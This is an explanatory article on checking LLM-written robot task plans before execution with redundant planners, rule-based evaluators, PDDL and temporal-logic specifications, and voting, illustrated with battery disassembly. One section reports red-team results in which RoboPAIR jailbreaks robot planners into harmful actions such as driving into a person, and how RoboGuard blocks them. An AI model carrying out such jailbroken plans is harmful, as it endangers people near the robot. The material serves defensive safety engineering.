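# Redundant planners and evaluators for checking AI-generated robot plans before execution

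## The parts of a plan-checking system and the faults it must catch

A plan-checking system is software that examines a robot's planned actions before the robot moves. These plans increasingly come from large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can turn a sentence like "take this battery apart" into a sequence of steps. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues describe LLM plans for physical tasks as plausible but frequently impossible to carry out in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*. Dangerous plans are a more serious problem than impossible ones because a robot can carry them out exactly as written.

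One remedy is redundancy, which means using more components than the job needs. Several planners propose plans, and separate evaluators must approve a plan before the robot moves. How much safety the extra components add depends largely on whether they fail on the same occasions.

"Planner" and "evaluator" are roles, and one model can fill both. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 study in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and, in a different set-up, judged whether such plans were valid. An evaluator can also be a few lines of fixed logic with no AI in it.

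### From an instruction to a movement

A robot turns an instruction into movement in four stages. Perception turns camera images into a description of the scene. Task planning uses that description and the instruction to produce a task plan, an ordered list of high-level actions such as "unscrew the cover, lift the cell". Motion planning finds a collision-free path for the robot's joints for each action. The controller turns the path into motor commands and corrects the arm when it drifts.

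Task planning is much older than LLMs. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional method, in which engineers write a domain description, which gives each action's preconditions and effects, and a problem description, which gives the starting state and the goal. For example, the action "lift the bar" might have the precondition "bolts removed" and the effect "bar off". A search program then looks for a chain of actions from start to goal. This method assumes a finite, predictable world with a fixed goal, and it handles clutter and change badly. LLM planners replace much of the hand-written model with general knowledge from their training text, which makes them more flexible but removes the guarantee that each step's preconditions hold.

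*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for two robot arms that remove parts of an electric-vehicle battery. Cameras on the arms feed an object detector that recognises five kinds of part. Software writes the detections out as text, with coordinates, and groups each part with the screws on top of it. An LLM uses this text and the operator's request to write an ordered list of parts to remove, and the system samples several such lists. The same LLM, under a different prompt, then checks the lists and passes on the first that meets its criteria for format, order, duplicates and the presence of each part in the scene. A short deterministic filter removes any item that does not match the scene text word for word. The motion software then expands each line into approach, grasp, retreat and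 place, and checks the arms' paths against each other. When seven volunteers tried the system, each read the list and pressed "Go" before anything moved.

The plan check in this chain sits between task planning and motion planning. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) likewise treats verification of the high-level plan as a separate step before execution. Because the plan is still text at this point, rejecting it takes a few seconds and damages nothing. The evaluator can also check the whole sequence, so it can catch a fifth step that depends on something missing from the second. A collision checker cannot do this because it checks one movement at a time.

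Checking plans before execution also has drawbacks. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only verification cannot establish whether a gripper can reach a part, and that the pipeline assumes reliable detections. The second limitation is arguably more serious for redundancy. Evaluators compare the plan only with a description of the battery, so if the detector labels a busbar as a cable, the planner and every evaluator work from the same mistake. Some protection therefore has to come during execution. Samani and Atkeson describe filters that alter an action as the robot executes it, and monitors that hand control to a fallback when the robot nears a violation.

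### A running example: two arms and a service plug

A simple example illustrates the faults, though real practice is much more complex. Two robot arms, A and B, dismantle an electric-vehicle battery pack whose lid is already off. The pack contains a battery module, a busbar (a metal bar that carries current between parts of the pack) and a service plug (a removable connector that breaks the high-voltage circuit when pulled out). The only safety requirement is that the service plug must be out before either arm touches the busbar.

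The order follows real procedure. In *Towards Reuse and Recycling of Lithium-ion Batteries*, Hathaway, Shaarawy and colleagues (2023) list 28 steps for taking a 2011 Nissan Leaf pack down to its cells. The service plug retainer comes off in step 1 and the first busbar in step 6. They also warn of hazards from charge left in the cells, and of thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that can end in fire. Pulling the plug breaks the circuit but doesn't drain the cells, so the requirement in the example is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

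A safe task plan for the example has six steps:

1. Arm A pulls out the service plug.
2. Arm A puts the plug in a tray.
3. Arm B unscrews the busbar.
4. Arm B lifts out the busbar.
5. Arm A unscrews the module.
6. Arm A lifts the module onto the bench.

A faulty plan is one that would break a safety requirement if the robot carried it out. Four types matter here.

| Fault | The plan | What could happen |
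|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Unscrew the busbar, lift it out, pull the service plug, put the plug in the tray, unscrew the module, lift the module | Arm B's tool touches the busbar while the circuit is live |
| Missing step | Unscrew the busbar, lift it out, unscrew the module, lift the module | The plug never comes out, so the same contact occurs |
| Invented object | Pull the plug, put it in the tray, unscrew the busbar, lift it out, unscrew the second busbar | The pack has no second busbar, and the tool drives towards whatever lies at the invented coordinates |
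| Harmful goal | The six safe steps, then drop the module into a shredder | Every step is possible and in order, and the charged module catches fire |

A single rule catches both the wrong order and the missing step: the plan is rejected at the first busbar action if no earlier step has removed the plug. Catching invented objects requires comparing the plan with the scene description. The filter that Erdogan and colleagues use deletes each entry that doesn't match and keeps the rest. Suppose a planner correctly lists the service plug first but garbles its coordinates, and the verifier misses the error. The filter would then delete the plug and pass on a list that starts with the busbar, turning a harmless typing error into the most dangerous plan in the table. Rejecting the whole plan would avoid this.

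Harmful goals are harder to catch. The shredder plan passes any check of format, order and presence because it is a sound plan for a harmful goal. To catch it, the system needs a rule stating which outcomes are unacceptable regardless of what the operator asked for. The criteria that Erdogan and colleagues describe for their verifier include no such rule.

Many defective plans are not faulty in this sense. Hariharan and colleagues list repeated actions and irrelevant steps among common errors, alongside missing actions and contradictions in state. A plan that fetches the tray twice wastes time but hurts nobody. This distinction affects how to read published correctness scores. Erdogan and colleagues tested their system on 200 real scenes with 600 requests, and the share of outputs that exactly matched an acceptable sequence rose from 76.1% with a single LLM to 82.4% with six samples, the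 verifier and the filter. Some of the remaining 17.6% may have been dangerous and others merely useless, but the score does not separate them.

### Misses and false rejections

An evaluator can err by approving a faulty plan (a miss) or rejecting a safe one (a false rejection). The miss rate is the share of all faulty plans that it approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of all safe plans that it rejects.

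The GPT-4 study that Samani and Atkeson discuss shows why a single accuracy figure will not do. GPT-4 judged 100 block-stacking plans, of which a symbolic validator had found 45 invalid. It accepted 38 of those 45 and rejected 1 of the 55 valid plans. That makes a miss rate of 84% and a false-rejection rate just under 2%. Overall the model was right 61 times in 100, which sounds mediocre but usable. As a safeguard it was close to worthless: without the check, 45% of the plans reaching the robot would have been invalid, and with it the figure is 38 out of 92, or 41%. (Invalid here means that a plan broke the rules of the puzzle or failed to reach the goal, and GPT-4 is by now an old model, so the arithmetic is more instructive than the rates.)

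Designers can easily reduce either missed faults or rejections of safe plans if they ignore the other. An evaluator that rejects every plan misses no faults, but the robot never disassembles the battery. Designers face the same tradeoff when they add evaluators and require all of them to approve a plan. A faulty plan then passes only if every evaluator misses the fault, but a single objection is enough to block a safe plan.

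### Four ways to arrange the components

The simplest form of redundancy runs identical copies of one planner and takes the majority answer.

> instruction → planner + planner + planner (the same program three times) → majority → robot

Diverse planners with a vote look similar from outside, but the planners differ in model, method or data.

> instruction → planner X + planner Y + planner Z → vote → robot

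Voting on plans is harder than voting on numbers. In the running example, the plan might be just as safe if arm A unscrewed the module before arm B started on the busbar. Three planners can produce three different, acceptable plans, so the designer must decide what counts as agreement.

A planner plus an evaluator divides the labour. The evaluator need not be able to write a plan, only to judge one.

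> instruction → planner → evaluator → robot if approved, stop if rejected

A planner plus a fallback adds somewhere to go after a rejection, often a simpler and more cautious method.

> instruction → planner → evaluator → robot if approved; if rejected → fallback → robot

Real systems mix these designs. Erdogan and colleagues sample one LLM three or six times with different random seeds, so their planners fall somewhere between identical copies and diverse ones. They then use an evaluator instead of taking a vote.

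All four arrangements predate LLM planners by decades. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea of comparing separate calculations to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended having different people do the same computation, preferably by different methods.

The modern version of the vote is N-version programming. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis presented it in 1977, after work that began at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1975. Two or more teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among the outputs. The teams could put questions only to a coordinating group, in writing, so that investigators could later search the record for mistakes that had spread from one team to another. The designer could also require the teams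 to use different programming languages, algorithms and tools.

The recovery block came out of research on system reliability that Brian Randell started at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970. It runs one program, called an alternate, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the state it had before the alternate ran and tries the next one, until one passes or none remain. A planner with a fallback is essentially a recovery block. A planner with only an evaluator is the smallest case, with one alternate and one test. Avizienis classes this case as fail-safe. It can detect a disagreement but has no alternative result, so it must shut down safely or invoke another recovery process.

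The recovery block relies on restoring an earlier state. Software can do this with its memory, but nothing can undo a cut cable or a short circuit. The recovery block still applies to robot plans because the acceptance test comes before execution, when only the text of the plan has to be restored.

### Why copies share design faults

Engineers have long used identical copies in hardware because parts such as transistors and bearings wear out at different times, so when one of three copies fails, the other two are probably sound. If each copy fails on a task with probability p, independently of the others, a majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, that is about 0.0003, less than a thirtieth of the failure probability of a single copy.

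The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, which is false for design faults. As Avizienis puts it, copying software also copies its dormant faults. The same input then triggers a fault in every copy. If a planner mishandles one task in a hundred, three copies will all mishandle that task in the same way, and the probability of failure stays at 0.01. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, therefore aimed to handle errors from leftover design flaws, particularly in system software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

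LLM planners blur this division a little. Their output is partly random, so two runs of one model on the same scene can differ, and some errors would not recur in another run. Erdogan and colleagues eliminated about a quarter of incorrect outputs using a single model, which suggests that some errors are of this kind, although the verifier and filter account for part of the improvement. Other errors come from what the model has learned, and resampling does not remove them. In the running example, if a new pack has its service plug in an unusual position and the model consistently treats the plug as part of the casing, all six sampled plans will leave the plug in.

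An evaluator that runs on the planner's own model may also repeat the misreading that produced a faulty plan, and so approve it. Samani and Atkeson warn that LLMs can make similar errors when they share a model, training data or context, so agreement between them overstates their reliability. They cite a molecule-design study in which every LLM tested underestimated the same quantity, so no reweighting of the models could remove the error.

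Diversity is the standard answer, though experiments have found that even separately written programs fail together more often than would be expected by chance. Part of the problem is the specification. Avizienis warned that its omissions and ambiguities can lead otherwise independent teams to make related faults. Researchers have tried giving teams separately written specifications, which helps against wording errors, but these specifications are all still based on the same user requirements. If those requirements never mention that the service plug must come out first, three different planners may each leave it in, and a rule-based evaluator built from the same requirements will have no rule for rejecting their plans.

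## Writing down what a safe plan is

A rule-based evaluator can enforce only rules written in a form that a program can check. These rules and the description of the world that gives them meaning make up the specification. Designers of robot planners write specifications mostly in PDDL, which describes what each action needs and changes, and linear temporal logic, which expresses what must always, never or eventually happen over a whole plan.

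### What each action needs and changes

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for the domain descriptions of traditional task planning. *Autonomous Electric Vehicle Battery Disassembly Based on NeuroSymbolic Computing* (2022) uses it for a robot that removes bolts from battery packs with five basic actions, such as "approach" and "insert". For the two-armed robot of the running example, the service-plug rule could look like this:

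```
(:action pull-plug
  :parameters (?a - arm)
  :precondition (not (plug-out))
  :effect (plug-out))

(:action unscrew-busbar
  :parameters (?a - arm)
  :precondition (plug-out)
  :effect (busbar-loose))

(:action lift-busbar
  :parameters (?a - arm)
  :precondition (and (plug-out) (busbar-loose))
  :effect (not (busbar-on)))
```

`:action` starts the definition of an action and names it. `:parameters` lists the blanks, and `?a - arm` is a blank that either arm can fill, so one definition covers both. `:precondition` gives what must be true immediately before the action, and `:effect` gives what becomes true or false afterwards. Names in brackets, such as `(plug-out)`, are facts about the scene. `and` and `not` have their ordinary meanings, and facts not listed in an effect stay the same.

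A program checks a plan by starting from the facts of the scene and going through the actions in order. For each action, it tests the precondition and then applies the effect. The plan that starts by unscrewing the busbar fails at that action because `(plug-out)` is still false.

Preconditions often don't concern safety. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated household robot nine skills whose preconditions cover only physical feasibility. The robot can switch on any switchable appliance it is standing next to, even when that is unsafe. In a PDDL description, someone has to add a safety rule to every action it concerns. If an engineer later adds a "wipe-busbar" action and forgets the `(plug-out)` precondition, a plan to wipe a live busbar will pass.

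### Rules about whole sequences

In linear temporal logic (LTL) the designer can state the rule once. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of steps, and its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each step. Let `touch_busbar` mean that an arm touches the busbar during the step, and `plug_out` that the plug is out when the step begins. The rule is then:

> `G(touch_busbar -> plug_out)`

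At every step, if an arm touches the busbar, the plug is out. These are the symbols that this rule and its variants need:

| Symbol | Reading | True when |
|---|---|---|
| `!p` | not | p is false at this step |
| `p & q` | and | p and q are both true at this step |
| `p -> q` | implies | q is true at this step, or p is false |
| `G p` | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| `F p` | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
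| `p U q` | until | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that |
| `p W q` | weak until | as for `U`, but q may also never become true, provided p then stays true |

LTL has no separate symbol for "never" because `G(!p)` expresses it. Strictly speaking, LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, so a program that checks finite plans needs a convention, such as assuming that the last step repeats forever.

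Small changes in a formula can change which plans it accepts. The formula `(!touch_busbar) W plug_out` forbids touching the busbar until the plug comes out, but imposes nothing after that, so it allows a plan to pull the plug, push it back in and then unscrew the busbar. Replacing `W` with `U` would also make the formula reject a plan that only photographs the pack, because `U` requires the plug to come out eventually.

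LTL suits rules that stretch over time, like the household rule that the robot must close the fridge if it has ever opened it. The problem of the forgotten action remains, because someone still has to define which actions make `touch_busbar` true. If they leave out wiping, the formula does not restrict it. The two languages also work together, since an LTL checker can use PDDL effects to determine when `plug_out` changes. Neither language helps much with quantities like the charge left in a cell or the force of a grip, unless someone first turns them into true-or-false statements.

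### People as writers and checkers

Specialists often make mistakes in LTL, even though it has only a handful of symbols. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers got 28% of their answers wrong when translating English into LTL and 15% wrong when translating LTL into English. Students in the 2021 round got 47% and 23% wrong. The most common mistake in writing LTL was leaving out `G`. The project began at a research talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's short introduction to LTL.

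If reading a formula is easier than writing one, it makes sense for a machine to write the formulas and a person to check them. Yang, Raman and colleagues built such a system in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024). A designer states each constraint in English, GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and an expert confirms or corrects the formula. Software combines the approved formulas and checks every action that the language-model planner proposes against them. If an action would break a constraint, the software blocks it, and the planner receives an explanation and tries again.

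The Safety Chip's tests used simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. The safety rate was the share of runs in which the robot never violated a constraint. When the constraints were translated into formulas and not checked, the rate was 84% for constraints on the order in which the robot visited rooms and 94% for constraints on handling objects. After experts checked the formulas, it was 100% for both. A planner that was only given the constraints in English, in its prompt, reached 56%. Mistranslation also made the robot fail more tasks. On the room tasks, the success rate rose from 76% to 98% after expert checking.

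The 100% score was close to guaranteed, because the software blocked any action that broke an expert-approved formula and the score counted violations of those same constraints. The 84% and the 94% are more informative because they show how much safety was lost in the translation step.

### RoboGuard: a trusted model writes the rules

Expert checking is slow, and it has to happen again whenever a new scene calls for new rules. In RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, a language model writes the formulas while the robot works. The designer supplies a list of the robot's functions and some general rules in English. In the main experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. RoboGuard then proceeds as follows:

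1. The robot's mapping software writes out the current map as text, listing regions, objects and the connections between them.
2. A language model separate from the planner, the "root-of-trust" model, reads the map and the rules. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user cannot talk it round.
3. The model reasons step by step about each rule and writes constraints for this particular map. If region 1 is a hazardous area, the constraint is `G(!goto(region_1))`.
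4. Software joins the constraints with "and", and converts the result into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each action moves the plan from one state to the next.
5. Software runs the proposed plan through the automaton. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, it goes to the robot. If not, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, with ten wordings of each. They ran the 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per method of attack. When the user asked directly for the harmful behaviour, the planner complied in 1.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. RoboGuard made far more difference against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request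 until the planner complies, succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacking program had access to RoboGuard's map and formulas and could adapt to them, it succeeded in 5.2%.

All ten harmless tasks still worked with the guard in place. This is only weak evidence about false rejections, since requests like "inspect the plant" are far from breaking any rule.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always yields a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. But "safe" in the proof means that the plan satisfies the generated formulas, so the guarantee holds in practice only if those formulas capture what the designer meant. They trace RoboGuard's failures to the step that generates the formulas, for example where the model needed to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. When they removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, successful attacks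 in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the automaton worked as before. Taheri and colleagues likewise traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their tests to a wrong formula.

Keeping the user's words from the rule-writing model removes one possible cause of the planner and guard failing together. In these experiments, they could still fail together because both used GPT-4o and relied on the same map.

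### SELP: voting on the translation

Models have become better at translating natural language into temporal logic since GPT-4o. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct only if it is equivalent to the intended formula, meaning that both are true of exactly the same sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, 91.0% of instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects, and 74.0% of sentences with nested conditions, such as "whenever this, then not that until the other". GPT-6 Astra was within three percentage points on each.

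A formula can also be valid but use the wrong names. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested models on requirements whose formulas had to use the names given in a supplied context. GPT-4o got 14.7% right even with five worked examples, and its main error was writing valid LTL with names that didn't match. This can make a rule ineffective without producing an error message. If the translator writes `touch_bus_bar` and no action ever makes that statement true, every plan satisfies `G(touch_bus_bar -> plug_out)`. The error is easy to catch, because a program can reject any formula that contains an unknown name.

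One way to catch errors of meaning is to translate the same instruction many times and take a vote. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues call their version equivalence voting. The system replaces the names of places and objects with letters, so that the translator only has to handle the logic. A language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of the instruction that spell out the order of events. A model specially trained in LTL then translates each paraphrase ten times, producing 200 formulas.

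One rule can be written in many forms, so counting only identical formulas would split the vote. For example, `G(touch_busbar -> plug_out)` and `!F(touch_busbar & !plug_out)` look different but accept the same plans. SELP therefore uses a program called Spot to test pairs of formulas for logical equivalence, and groups the equivalent ones. It takes its answer from the largest group and turns the letters back into names. The chosen formula then constrains the planner directly. Whenever the next action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, SELP sets that action's probability to zero and the planner picks another.

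Voting raised SELP's translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone navigation, and from 87.4% to 95.2% for moving blocks on a table. Wu and colleagues justify the vote by noting that majority voting gives high confidence when a translator is right more than half the time. This is true if the errors are independent, but then a translator that is right 88% of the time would almost never lose a vote among 200 samples. SELP still chose a wrong formula for 2% of the drone instructions and nearly 5% of the block-moving ones, so wrong readings of those instructions must have been common enough to outvote the right one.

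SELP's gains come from the whole system, which combines voting with a specially trained planner and blocks unsafe actions as the planner writes. Its safety rate, here the share of plans that satisfied the entire task specification, was 95.2% for drone navigation and 93.6% for manipulation. These rates were 10.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than those of the Safety Chip, the best competing language-model planner. Without the blocking, SELP's safety rate fell by 14.4 and 24.0 points. Wu and colleagues do not mention any expert check of the Safety Chip's formulas in this comparison, although such a check had brought the Safety Chip to 100% in its original tests.

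### One wrong rule, every evaluator

Suppose a translator turns the service-plug rule into `F(plug_out & F touch_busbar)`. This formula means that at some point the plug is out and, at that moment or later, an arm touches the busbar. The designer wanted a prohibition, but the formula is a fair translation of the command "pull the plug, then work on the busbar", so the mistake is easy to make.

Now a planner proposes the following plan:

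1. Arm A unscrews the module.
2. Arm B unscrews the busbar.
3. Arm A pulls out the service plug.
4. Arm B lifts out the busbar.

At step 2 the tool touches a live busbar. But the plug is out by step 4, when the arm touches the busbar again, so the formula is true and a rule-based evaluator approves the plan. A second rule-based evaluator that uses the same formula also approves it, even if another team wrote it in another programming language. A simulator that raises an alarm only when the formula is violated approves it too. An AI evaluator whose prompt defines safety by this formula may well do the same, unless its general knowledge about batteries overrides the prompt.

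Some invented numbers show how this limits redundancy. Say that for 2% of faulty plans, the rule that should have stopped them is wrong, and every evaluator therefore misses them. For the rest, each evaluator independently misses one plan in ten. With n evaluators, the probability that all of them approve a faulty plan is

> 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ

This is 11.8% with one evaluator, about 3.0% with two and 2.1% with three. Adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 2%. At that point, an hour spent working on the rules helps more than adding another evaluator.

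### Catching a wrong rule

The easiest check is a set of test plans whose correct verdicts the designer already knows. The table compares the correct rule with three plausible mistakes and shows that the choice of plans matters a great deal. Mistake 1 is `touch_busbar -> plug_out`, which lacks the `G` and so applies only to the first step. Mistake 2 is the mistranslation above, and mistake 3 is `(!touch_busbar) U plug_out`.

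| Test plan | Correct rule | Mistake 1 | Mistake 2 | Mistake 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe six-step plan | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Busbar removed first, plug pulled afterwards | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Plug never pulled, busbar removed first | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Module unscrewed, busbar unscrewed, plug pulled, busbar lifted | reject | **approve** | **approve** | reject |
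| Plug pulled, plug put back, busbar unscrewed | reject | **approve** | **approve** | **approve** |
| Camera inspection, nothing touched | approve | approve | **reject** | **reject** |

The first three plans are the obvious ones to try, and all four formulas handle them correctly, so a designer who tested only those would have no reason to suspect any mistakes. The last three plans expose all of the mistakes. They cover cases where the dangerous action isn't the first, where someone undoes the precaution, and where the task doesn't involve the hazard at all.

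Comparing separately written rules can produce such plans automatically. Two people formalise the requirement independently, and a tool like Spot tests whether their formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, some sequence satisfies one formula and violates the other, and the two people can examine it to decide which formula is right. This method finds mistakes in formalisation. To catch a missing requirement as well, they need to work from different source material, such as the manufacturer's dismantling instructions for one and a list of electrical hazards for the other.

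Human review also helps, but reviewers can share misconceptions, as models can. In the survey by Greenman and colleagues, half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in the last round confused `U` with `W` when translating formulas into English. A second reviewer with the same training might well approve the same wrong formula. However, the researchers in the survey made very few errors when judging whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, so reviewers should probably see test plans and verdicts next to each formula.

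The model of the world needs review too, because a correct rule is useless if `plug_out` becomes true while the plug is still in. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine in which a simple chatbot goes through the model action by action, asking whether the robot can bring about each precondition and whether each effect follows. A person working with ChatGPT amends the model. A team reviewing `pull-plug` this way might find that a plug can stick halfway. They could then add a voltage measurement and make its result a precondition for touching the busbar. In a simulated Mars mission, the amended models' performance on 200 random planning tasks levelled off after about six rounds. ChatGPT proposed all the new facts and actions in these trials and a person chose among them, so a hazard ChatGPT never mentioned would have stayed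 out of the model.

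## Running several planners and combining their plans

Once the specification is ready, the designer has to decide which planners will use it and how to combine their plans into one. The extra plans can come from repeated samples of one language model, different language models, or a classical planner, which is a program that searches a PDDL description for a sequence of actions.

### Choosing the planners

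Sampling one model several times is the easiest to set up, and it exposes mistakes that depend on chance. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, which commit the model to a wrong path and which the model often repeats.

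Agreement worked better as a filter. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. Accuracy barely changed for the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro. These were question-answering tasks, so the exact rates probably don't apply to robots.

Different models can expose each other's habitual mistakes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places, along with the strategy for solving it. Voting on each move raised GPT-5.2's success rate at size 14 from 36% to 100%. At size 15 the rate stayed at 0%, because the model chose wrongly more than half the time on a few "hard steps". These steps were largely different for different models, so a second model might well have chosen correctly on them.

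Combining models that predict the results of a robot's movements can similarly improve planning. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) had three separately trained models choose movements by consensus in a simulated pushing task. They succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for one model. One model that considered three times as many candidate movements succeeded 89.3% of the time, so the improvement came from combining models, not from the extra computation. Across their experiments, combining models helped more when the models' errors differed more.

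A classical planner differs from a language model in method as well as in training. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested both kinds on 360 new planning tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning classical planner, solved 234. The two were strong in different domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but 16 of 45 in another where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

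For safety, it matters more that classical planners and language models fail differently. A language model can skip a precondition in the PDDL description, which a sound classical planner never does. But a classical planner uses only that description. If someone forgot to write `(plug-out)` as a precondition for touching the busbar, the classical planner's plan may leave the plug in. A language model might still pull the plug, because its training data included text about busbars. Language models do use the meaning of names. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205, while the classical planners' results did not change. A disagreement between the two kinds of planner can therefore point to a gap in the specification.

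This advantage shrinks if the language model also writes the classical planner's input. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a design called LLM+P, in which a language model translates the task into a PDDL problem and a classical planner solves it. If the translation wrongly lists the service plug as already out, the classical planner produces a plan that is correct for the PDDL problem but not for the actual task.

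| Planners | Faults that a disagreement can expose | Faults that all the planners may share |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | Chance errors, such as one garbled coordinate | Anything the model consistently gets wrong |
| Different language models | Chance errors and one model's habitual mistakes | Errors from similar training text, the same prompt or the same scene description |
| A language model and a classical planner with separately written input | Preconditions that the language model skips, and some rules missing from the PDDL | A wrong scene description, or a hazard that neither the PDDL nor the language model covers |

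### When safe plans look like disagreement

Unlike numbers, plans have no middle value that a vote can select. The battery example has only six actions, but they can be done in nine safe orders, assuming that arm A must put the plug down before doing anything else, each part must be unscrewed before it is lifted, and the busbar must come off before the module. Three error-free planners that each picked one of these orders at random would produce three different plans 69% of the time. Real planners favor some orders over others, so they would match more often, but longer plans usually have many more possible orders. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that the chance of an exact match between samples approaches zero as each sample contains more decisions.

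Suppose three planners propose these plans:

| Step | Planner X | Planner Y | Planner Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull plug | Unscrew module | Unscrew module |
| 2 | Put plug in tray | Pull plug | **Unscrew busbar** |
| 3 | Unscrew busbar | Put plug in tray | Pull plug |
| 4 | Lift busbar | Unscrew busbar | Put plug in tray |
| 5 | Unscrew module | Lift busbar | Lift busbar |
| 6 | Lift module | Lift module | Lift module |

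Suppose three planners produce different plans, X, Y and Z. X and Y are safe, but Z touches a live busbar at step 2. If the system compares the plans word for word, each gets one vote and the robot stops, even though two of the three planners found a safe plan. To count the votes properly, the system needs a rule for deciding when two different plans are equivalent.

One simple test for agreement between plans ignores the order of their actions. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) formally defines two plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times. This definition covers only plans that are already valid. If a designer applied it to unchecked plans, X, Y and Z would count as equivalent, and the robot might carry out Z.

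A stricter test also requires validity. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) uses Bäckström's 1998 definitions, in which one plan is a reordering of another if both are valid and contain the same actions. X and Y pass this test and Z fails it, provided the specification includes the `(plug-out)` precondition. But a rule-based evaluator with the same specification would have rejected Z without a vote. Voting adds protection only against faults that the rules don't cover, so the equivalence test shouldn't depend entirely on those rules.

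A more cautious approach treats every difference in order as a real disagreement unless the designer has declared the two actions interchangeable. Here the designer could declare that the robot may unscrew the module before or after any of the plug and busbar actions. X and Y then count as the same plan, and Z loses 2–1 because it reverses the plug and the busbar. If the designer forgets to declare a harmless pair, the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily. The opposite approach, listing only the orders that matter, is riskier because if the designer forgets a pair, a faulty plan can be counted as a vote for a safe one.

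Different wording can also make plans appear to disagree, since "pull the service plug" and "remove the high-voltage disconnect" may be the same action. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing. This would reduce false disagreements, but the judging model could mistakenly group a faulty plan with a safe one.

### Voting on the next action

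It is easier to match single actions than whole plans. Meyerson and colleagues used this idea in MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER kept sampling a language model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p, the samples are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

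> pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 3 and p = 0.9, this is about 99.9%. With p = 0.4 it is only 23%, so voting makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. This is why voting couldn't get GPT-5.2 past its hard steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, with k = 3, and completed the puzzle without error. It also discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The puzzle suited exact matching because the prompt fixed a strategy that left one correct move at each step, whereas a robot often has several correct actions to choose from.

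Zhang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Vote-Tree-Planner*, used votes on the next action for simulated household robots. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes 30 plans, and software collects every distinct command in them.
2. GPT-3.5 arranges these commands into 20 new plans.
3. Software merges plans that start with the same commands into a tree. Each command in the tree carries one vote for every plan that reaches it by that route.
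4. The robot tries the command with the most votes. If the command fails, the robot tries the one with the next most votes, and it backs up when no options remain.

Without the second attempts in step 4, following the votes completed 43% of tasks, while picking branches at random completed 33%. Allowing second attempts raised the success rate for following the votes to 48%.

The method detects a bad command by executing it, which is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous near high voltage. The robot also looks for an alternative only after a command fails, and unscrewing a live busbar might not fail, since the screws may come out normally.

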